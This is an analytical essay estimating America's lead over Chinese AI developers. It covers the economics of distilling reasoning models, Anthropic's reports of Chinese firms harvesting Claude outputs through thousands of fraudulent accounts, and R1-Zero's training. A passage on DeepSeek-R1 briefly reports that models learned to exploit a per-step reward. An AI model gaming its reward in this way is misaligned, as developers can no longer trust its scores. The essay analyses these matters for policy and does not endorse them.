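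Changes to an index can widen or narrow the measured gap, and they can create an apparent trend where there is none. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between August and late November, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the ones it added. In August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each scored 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. Kimi's 13-point drop probably reflects the new tests, since a newer model is unlikely to be that much worse than the old one. New American models also account for some of the wider gap, but the published scores don't show how much.

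At least one error makes the lead look longer than it is. UK AISI didn't adjust its setup to get the best out of each open-weight model, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined user with the weights could get more out of them than UK AISI did.

### The lead in December 2026

I estimate the American lead in general capability at six to nine months. The low end comes from the latest broad comparisons of released models, which cluster around six and a half months. The high end adds ChinaTalk's two months for models held back before release, and the case of Mythos suggests this is about right. David Sacks's figure of "six to nine months" happens to match.

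A lead of three or four months is hard to defend now. Estimates that low either cover only open-weight models, mostly from before the autumn's American releases, or measure a single skill. A lead of more than nine months is possible if training aimed at the tests greatly inflates Chinese models' scores, but nobody has shown that it does. The lead may be close to zero in some kinds of coding, but it is probably near or above the top of the range in carrying out long cyberattacks without human help.

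## Why copying a reasoning model costs less than discovering one

Copying keeps a follower close to the leader only if it costs much less than the original work. Here the leader is the developer with the stronger model (the teacher). The follower, which may be Chinese or American, trains its own model (the student) on the teacher's outputs.

The leader and the follower both start from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The leader then has to find out which ways of reasoning lead to right answers, while the follower can train on the ones the leader found.

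### What the leader pays for

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, describes this search and some of its failures. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (weights). These models got no better at competition maths, and they started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. RL on its own began to work with models of 32 billion parameters or more, although in a separate experiment it also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of a solution instead of the final answer, but steps were hard to define and to check automatically, and models learned to exploit the reward.

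RL also needs tasks that a computer can mark. A maths problem with a single numerical answer is easy to mark, but a programming problem needs a set of test cases, and an essay has no right answer. When DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful R1's answers were, the scores kept rising while R1 got worse at programming contests.

Even with good tasks, most attempts at a hard problem teach the model little. DeepSeek had its model attempt each question 16 times, writing up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. Leaving aside a separate reward for formatting, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The training method then compared each attempt with the other 15:

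advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, and one that solves it once in 1,000 tries will fail them all about 98% of the time.

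DeepSeek says its successful runs used 147,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour), which cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the base model, the trials on smaller models and the researchers' pay.

### What the follower gets from a trace

A follower sends the teacher a large set of questions and saves its reasoning traces and answers. It throws away answers it can tell are wrong, then fine-tunes a base model on the rest, which means continuing the model's training on a small, specialised set of text. At each point in a trace, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student to reduce this quantity, added up over the whole trace:

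loss = −Σ log(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

This is how developers train base models in the first place, so the follower needs no new method.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and less than a tenth of a bit on average if the model succeeds only once in 100 tries. It doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong or which part of a successful one mattered. The average example in DeepSeek's training data is 5,355 tokens long, and each token corrects the student a little. These traces include tokens that are hard to guess, such as those where the teacher identifies a mistake and tries another approach. The student could have guessed most of the tokens, however, so a trace doesn't hold thousands of times more information than a reward.

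*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for a simplified reasoning task. A student trained on traces from an RL-trained model becomes about as efficient at finding answers as that model. A student trained on the other fine-tuning data analysed in the paper can need exponentially more computation. The paper attributes the difference to the backtracking in the RL-trained model's traces.

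### Distillation against RL on the same model

To test distillation, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, roughly half of them maths problems and a quarter programming. It used them to fine-tune six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with no RL afterwards. The fine-tuning used only text, which is all a customer would get through an API.

DeepSeek also ran RL for more than 10,000 steps on one of the same base models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B. The table compares the two results with R1's scores. AIME is an American maths contest for strong high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

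| Test | 32B model after RL | 32B model distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test. The paper doesn't give its training cost, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The examples contain 4.3 billion tokens and DeepSeek went through them two or three times, so the total is about 2 × 10²¹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for DeepSeek's chips, that takes about 1,400 GPU-hours, which would cost 2,800 dollars at DeepSeek's price.

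The examples cost DeepSeek another 10,000 dollars. A competitor that had to buy 4.3 billion tokens at, say, 10 dollars per million would pay 43,000 dollars. On these figures, someone who already had the base model could get about nine tenths of R1's AIME score for between a twentieth and a sixth of what R1's successful runs cost. The saving is larger in practice because DeepSeek also paid for failed runs.

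A more recent experiment seems to contradict DeepSeek's. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models from several families with distillation and with reinforcement learning (RL), using the same questions for both. RL led to a higher average score across three maths tests in almost every case.

The likely explanation is the difference in teachers. DeepSeek's student learned from R1, which has 671 billion parameters and was far better than anything RL had produced at the student's size. Most of the students in the 2026 experiment learned from a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself gone through the same RL programme. The amount of data may matter too, since DeepSeek's student had 800,000 examples. If the teacher is the main reason, copying helps a follower less as it catches up.

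Javaheri and colleagues also tried distillation followed by RL on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the combination beat either method alone. To explain this, they measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised that rate more than RL did, because it taught the student approaches it would otherwise rarely have tried. RL was better at making the student choose a good approach on its first attempt.

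A follower gets more from its own RL if it distils first. If distillation raises a student's chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success rises from under 2% to 56%, so RL has more successes to reward. The follower's later progress can therefore depend partly on the leader's model, even when it comes from the follower's own training.

### A thousand examples and a few dollars

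In early 2025, several research teams tried to find out how little data distillation needs. *Sky-T1*, from the NovaSky group at UC Berkeley, describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Training took 19 hours on eight chips and cost about $450. The Qwen model's score on the AIME math exam rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 50% for QwQ.

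In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking answer them all, and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped made it reason for longer and raised the score to 56.7%, compared with Gemini's 60%.

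Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used only 817 examples and reached 57.1%.

These costs are for the final training run only. The s1 team also generated about 58,000 traces that it didn't use, and had Claude grade answers and sort questions by subject. The LIMO team chose its problems from tens of millions, using R1 and a model trained on R1's outputs to remove the easy ones. Both teams started with base models that someone else had trained.

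When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, the AIME score was about 30 points lower on average than with their final selection of 1,000. Training on all 59,000 examples was not much better than training on that selection. A follower can therefore train on very little data, but it may need to collect a lot first.

The scores are less precise than they look because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. When the Berkeley and s1 teams tested the same Qwen model before training it, one reported five correct answers and the other eight. Distillation raised scores by much more than this three-problem gap, but the gap is not small compared with the differences between the student models.

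### The student's own ability

Two years earlier, copying had seemed not to work. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style without its accuracy. On tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, they did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

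Later results overturned that conclusion for maths and programming. By then, students had worked reasoning to copy rather than chat answers, and they started from much better base models. More data can't be the reason, because s1 used far fewer examples than the 2023 team. Ye and colleagues report that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. They argue that a modern base model already contains the mathematical knowledge, and that a few good examples train it to use that knowledge.

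Nearly half of s1's 1,000 traces ended in a wrong answer, yet the student still improved, so it was probably learning how to approach problems rather than facts. But so few examples don't bring out everything a student can do. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples from a stronger teacher, scored 16 points higher on AIME.

The 2023 paper's main advice, to work on better base models, has held up well. In DeepSeek's experiment, the AIME score fell from 72.6% with 32 billion parameters to 69.7% with 14 billion, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Size wasn't the only factor, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70%, slightly below the Qwen model with 32 billion.

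Small models also need more examples. *Z1* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter student that trained on 1,000 of R1's traces and scored 79.2% on MATH-500. DeepSeek's student of the same size trained on 800,000 examples and scored 92.8%, though it also started from a version of Qwen specialised in maths. With so little data, a small model may learn more from RL than from copying traces. *LIMR* (2025) found that RL on 1,389 well-chosen problems could match or beat RL on 8,523, and that RL was particularly effective compared with fine-tuning for small models with limited data.

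A follower therefore can't use distillation to avoid building a strong base model, unless somebody else releases one. China's leading developers train their own base models, so the performance lost by distilling into a smaller model matters less to them than to a university team.

### Narrow gains

Another finding from the 2023 study still holds in a weaker form. The student models improved at answering factual questions when they trained on about 6,000 examples of exactly that kind. Copying worked when the training data matched the test, but the gains did not extend to everything else.

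The 2025 students show a similar pattern. NovaSky described its model as on a par with o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. That was true in maths, where it scored 43.3% on AIME against o1-preview's 40%, but not on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, where it scored 56.8% against 75.2%. The s1 model also beat o1-preview on AIME but scored more than 13 points lower on GPQA.

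Training a model on more subjects also takes work. When the Berkeley team mixed programming examples into its maths data, its model's AIME score fell from 43.3% to 36.7%. The score recovered only after the team added harder problems in both subjects. None of these experiments tested long tasks on a computer, which matter more now than they did in early 2025.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

The loss formula rewards a student for matching the teacher's next token, so imitation alone does not train it to do better than the teacher. The 32B students described above all scored below their teachers on AIME. An April 2026 White House memorandum went further, claiming that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

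A model trained on another model's outputs can still outperform its teacher, as R1's own training shows. Partway through, DeepSeek generated solutions with an unfinished version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and fine-tuned the original base model on them, along with some other data. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, the teacher had solved 30.4% and the new model solved 33.2%, rising to 34.4% after a further round of RL. Checking the answers had probably added information that the teacher lacked, since it kept most of the teacher's mistakes out of the training data. The gains were small, however, and on problems of medium difficulty the new model didn't pass its teacher until after the RL.

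One company's model may also have outperformed the competitor's model it was distilled from. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios built from unpublished flaws his team had found, so Z.ai could not have trained on them. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which Z.ai allegedly distilled.

But nobody has shown that Z.ai distilled Opus 4.6, or how much of GLM-5.1's ability came from its own RL. By the time Lebovic published, Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models that beat GLM-5.1 on the same scenarios. The result is good evidence that a copy need not be worse at everything, but much weaker evidence that copying can put a follower ahead overall. DeepSeek's researchers call distillation economical and effective, but think going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale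 RL.

### What copying saves in computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much computing power distillation can save a follower with a limited supply, based on how much more training a base model would need to match a distilled one. For the Qwen models distilled from R1, the saving is a factor of a hundred or more on a test of competition maths, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond. The larger figure is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power it takes to copy a model's abilities in general.

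For broad abilities, Epoch AI looks for models that keep about 95% of the original's performance across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Other methods also contributed, so distillation reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But mini models are often worse at recalling facts, which may not show up in preference votes.

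From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can bring several-fold savings across a broad set of abilities. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. The examples measure different savings, one in data and the other in parameters, and neither converts directly into savings in computing power. Still, "several-fold" is a better estimate for the debate over slowing down than a figure from a single maths test.

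The leader can distil too, but only from its own models, because a developer at the frontier has no more advanced model to learn from, as the Hindustan Times points out. Distillation therefore narrows the gap in effective computing power. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and "several-fold" means three to five times, then while it is copying, the follower can do what would otherwise take 30% to 50% of the leader's computing power.

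Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to close a tenfold gap in computing power. A model usually needs large-scale RL of its own to reason well across many kinds of task, so the follower still has to build the training tasks and pay for the model's attempts at them. Copying also helps only with abilities that the leader already has and lets others use. To develop any others, the follower must search as the leader did, with a tenth of the computing power.

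## How much of the followers' progress comes from the leader

Here the leader is the United States and the follower is China's developers taken together. If distillation lets them use several times less computing power, it could explain much of how they stay close, provided they copy on a large enough scale. They also learn from American work in ways that don't involve collecting a model's outputs. This section estimates how many more months behind they would be today if they had learned nothing from American work, through distillation or otherwise.

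### The channels

Followers can use a model's outputs for more than imitation, in ways that distillation experiments don't measure. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades as the reward for its own RL. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused Alibaba of also using Claude as a research assistant to help develop its training infrastructure and its RL environments (the tasks and software in which a model practises).

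Followers also learn from published work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

Sometimes followers benefit just from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in this way, some with several times less computing power. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would be moving ahead in the meantime.

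Staff who change employers take knowledge with them, to the leader as well as to the follower. Epoch AI says most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports a Stanford finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States is slowing to a trickle. That strengthens China's own research, but it probably reduces how much knowledge returning staff bring to China, because people who never worked in an American laboratory have no inside knowledge to take home.

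Followers can also wait for prices to fall. ChinaTalk says leading developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and RL environments, which sellers often offer to more customers some months later at much lower prices. In its hypothetical example, a follower pays a tenth of the original price.

The last channel is theft of model weights or unpublished methods. ChinaTalk lists it among the ways China gains from American progress but doesn't estimate how many months it saves. Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad also help China's developers, but they don't count as spillover here because they add to a follower's computing power, not to what it learns from the leader.

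### What Anthropic counted

Model outputs are the only channel with published large-scale counts, and most of the numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven laboratories. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports more than 180 million messages from five of them. The four largest totals available add up to about 190 million, including the figure for Z.ai (also called Zhipu) in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

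| Company | Anthropic's account | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | not given | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | not given | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | not given | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
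| Z.ai | September 2026 | June to July | over 3.4 million |

These volumes are far larger than the distillation experiments needed. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion in the data DeepSeek used to distil R1. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, they totalled more than a trillion tokens. Anthropic says that its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

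The February account also has the best evidence that followers want the newest model in particular. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting outputs, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new one.

But the totals don't show how many examples the companies trained on. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of such exchanges. Any it didn't save gave its customers better answers without improving its models.

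Anthropic did the counting itself, from logs that outsiders can't inspect. It attributes the campaigns to named companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, account details and, in some of the February cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. But some of the accounts it links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account can't always be attributed to a single company. Its account numbers are also hard to reconcile. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic said Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September it described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. These may be counts of different things. The June and September totals cover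 some of the same weeks, so they can't be added together. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, which it says the campaigns help to justify.

### Evidence from elsewhere

OpenAI and the American government have made accusations similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies that they said had mined American models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. The agencies may have their own sources, but the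 American government is a party to the dispute.

Chinese documents are better evidence, because the people who wrote them had no reason to exaggerate. Reuters reviewed more than 300 of them, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements, for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the appeal is that a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then reuse it as training data.

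The papers show that distillation from American models is common and that Chinese researchers describe it openly, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts. Reuters's examples involve thousands of answers, not millions, and often fairly old American models. The Hindustan Times adds that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests distillation, though a model could also learn to call itself by those names from American chatbots' text on the public internet.

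The accused have mostly not answered in detail. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and neither Alibaba nor the university responded about the papers. Several of China's leading developers deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

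Chinese commentators make the same defence. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-owned Global Times that the charges were a "kick away the ladder" tactic (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). They are right about the technique. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself sells tools for distilling its models. But a defence of distillation in general leaves open whether the companies used thousands of false accounts, and how much they gained.

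### Turning copying into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made the most explicit estimate of that gain. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the fact that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that unauthorised distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

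Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. A gain of 6.5 months is therefore two doublings, which means that distillation does as much for China's developers as having four times the computing power. In general:

months gained = months per doubling × log₂(saving in computing power)

A fourfold saving is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk says IFP calibrated its figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models, and Epoch AI relies on the same experiments. They gave very different savings in maths and in science, so any single number for general ability involves a good deal of judgement.

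It is also uncertain how many months of progress a doubling of computing power is worth. If it is worth 3.25 months, the American frontier advances each year, through more chips and better methods together, by as much as a 13-fold increase in computing power would bring. One check is how fast the computing power needed to match an existing score falls. A contributor to *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a 16- to 26-fold fall each year reasonable, if slightly high. At that rate, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, and no prospect of more, would need 10 to 12 months to match the leader's present score, which is close to IFP's 13 months. But part of the fall comes from distillation, so the wait would be longer without it.

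The table shows how the answer changes with both assumptions. Each cell gives the number of months China gains from distillation, followed in brackets by the American lead that would remain if only computing power and distillation mattered.

| Saving from distillation | 2.5 months per doubling | 3.25 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 (7.5) | 3.3 (9.8) | 4.0 (12.0) |
| Threefold | 4.0 (6.0) | 5.2 (7.8) | 6.3 (9.7) |
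| Fourfold | 5.0 (5.0) | 6.5 (6.5) | 8.0 (8.0) |
| Fivefold | 5.8 (4.2) | 7.5 (5.5) | 9.3 (6.7) |

IFP's assumptions leave a lead of 6.5 months, very near the average of seven that Epoch AI has measured. This match doesn't confirm the assumptions, because different ones give similar leads. A twofold saving with 2.5 months per doubling leaves 7.5 months, and a fivefold saving with 4 months per doubling leaves 6.7. Both fit an American lead of six to nine months, but distillation shortens the lead by 2.5 months in the first case and by more than nine in the second.

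If the American advantage in computing power is tenfold, the figure Epoch AI uses, it would alone give a lead of about 10.8 months, at 3.25 months per doubling. If distillation cut the computing power China needs to a quarter, it would shorten that lead by 6.5 months, to 4.3 months, which is less than recent broad comparisons suggest. Either the saving is smaller than fourfold or something else is holding China back.

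IFP's calculation also attributes the whole difference between 13 months and the measured lead to distillation. This implies that published methods, cheaper datasets and China's own inventions have together done nothing to close the gap. That could be true only if their effects are all small, or if American companies benefit from them just as much.

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months, so distillation would shorten the gap by slightly less than that. Khan and IFP agree on the proportion, but his figure is lower in months, mainly because he starts from a shorter lead.

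### The case that the progress is home-grown

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" China's progress. He pointed to methods that Chinese developers had published and American researchers recognised as real advances. One is DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In a standard language model, each token draws on every token before it, which takes a lot of computing power and memory in long texts. DeepSeek's design reduces both. Moonshot's different design for the same problem can handle up to a million tokens. Chinese companies have also worked hard on storing a model's weights as less precise numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run.

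A June 2026 blog post, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further, arguing that outputs from the best models are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that China's developers would not slow substantially without them. It grants that these outputs are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning. Two people familiar with those developers' work similarly told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An American official, however, told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed.

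How much a company needs to distil may depend on what data it has. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that developers distil mainly to fix a shortage of data quickly. If so, a company with plenty of its own data should lose little by not distilling. ByteDance is a partial test, since its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. Yet its founder has reportedly acknowledged that it is falling behind because it doesn't distil other firms' models. Chatbot conversations are probably a poor substitute for worked solutions to hard programming problems.

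The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, draws the opposite conclusion. Its paper *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025, and that a regular cycle of copying explains this better than independent invention. But we would also expect a steady lag if both countries were advancing on their own and the ratio between their computing power stayed the same. Epoch AI offers that explanation, though only as a weak guess.

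Comparing progress across different abilities is more informative. ChinaTalk observes that China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, and that this is also where it seems to have copied most. MiniMax's copying campaign, for example, concentrated on agentic coding. This is evidence that copying helped China catch up, but it isn't decisive, because a follower's own RL should also work unusually well in coding, where a computer can check the code by running it.

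Epoch AI responds to the argument that Chinese developers' progress is home-grown by arguing that good ideas spread in both directions. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and examine its open weights, so efficiency gains in China soon reach the United States, and the ratio between the two countries hardly changes. Epoch AI also doubts that developers with less computing power invent faster, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI and Google were behind many of the most important advances, including reasoning models. By the same reasoning, China's gains from American papers are limited. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need to spend so much on experiments if they could copy everything that mattered.

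This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese ingenuity explains the short lead, but it doesn't address Chan's evidence on whether China's developers could keep improving with less to copy. Those developers can also learn from each other, which an American slowdown would not interrupt. Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) says China's open approach is speeding up development among its own laboratories.

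### A range

A reasonable estimate is that spillover puts China's developers four to eight months ahead of where they would otherwise be. The low end assumes that distillation gives a threefold saving, that each doubling is worth only 2.5 months, and that the other channels add nothing. The high end adds a month or two to IFP's 6.5 months for cheaper datasets, published methods and other channels. ChinaTalk also says the total is probably "a bit larger" than the effect of distillation alone.

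If the American lead is six to nine months, this implies that China would be 10 to 17 months behind without spillover. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 or 14 months is in the middle of that range. The range applies to the period when Chinese companies could collect outputs by the million. Anthropic says its newer defences have since cut the amount collected by 90–99%. If that lasts, less of China's future progress will come from these outputs.

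## What followers can do without the leader's outputs

The history of reasoning models shows that followers can do more than copy, but leaves open how much they would slow without the leader's outputs. This rules out the strong form of the reply, in which followers would stall once they had copied everything the leader had released, and could never overtake a leader that paused. The leader here is the United States, and the followers are mostly Chinese, though a French company and an American research institute also provide useful tests.

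### R1-Zero: learning to reason without examples

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and hid its reasoning traces. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and published R1 on 20 January 2025. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* (Am I Stronger Yet?) describes the early consensus that R1 was mostly less capable than o1 but well ahead of everyone else's models on many tasks.

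The best evidence that DeepSeek could do this alone is R1-Zero, an experimental model it built while developing R1. DeepSeek's paper describes how the model was trained.

1. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning.
2. It gave the model questions in maths, programming, science and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. The instructions didn't say how to reason.
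3. The model made 16 attempts at each question.
4. Simple rules marked the attempts. A program compared maths answers with the correct ones and ran code against test cases. The model also earned a small reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.
5. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adjusted the model's weights, and the process began again with new questions.

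Each step used 32 questions, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, so the model made more than five million attempts in total.

GRPO takes each attempt's advantage, A, which is positive if the attempt did better than its group's average, and changes the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the attempts:

min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − β × D

Here r is the probability that the updated model would write the attempt, divided by the probability for the model that wrote it. Clip(r) is the same ratio held within fixed limits around 1. For a good attempt, raising r increases the quantity only until r reaches the upper limit, so one lucky answer can't change the model too much in a single update. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

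During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME maths contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to o1's 79.2%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, the score was 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It also began to check its work and try other approaches, though the rules rewarded only right answers and the correct format.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then used more RL and further fine-tuning. R1 still lacked some of what later models needed, such as optimisation for software engineering and a built-in way to call other programs.

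### Whether R1 had learned from OpenAI

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had copied its models. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. A year later, OpenAI told lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract outputs for R1's successor. The memo is about DeepSeek's later conduct and gives little information about how it trained R1.

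DeepSeek answered the charge in the peer-reviewed version of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said that the base model's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added text written by OpenAI's models. But some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

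DeepSeek's admission concerns the base model and does little to explain R1-Zero's reasoning. The base model's data ended in July 2024, before o1 was released, so any ChatGPT answers in it came from models that were poor at this kind of problem. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best general model that summer, scored about 9% on the same AIME contest. Indirect copying may have given DeepSeek a better base model, but it can't account for most of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9%.

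DeepSeek also used RL on a small maths model that Alibaba had released before o1, and the resulting model beat GPT-4o on AIME. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the paper's reviewers, told *Nature* he couldn't be certain that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs. But other teams' attempts to reproduce the method suggested to him that it worked well enough without those outputs.

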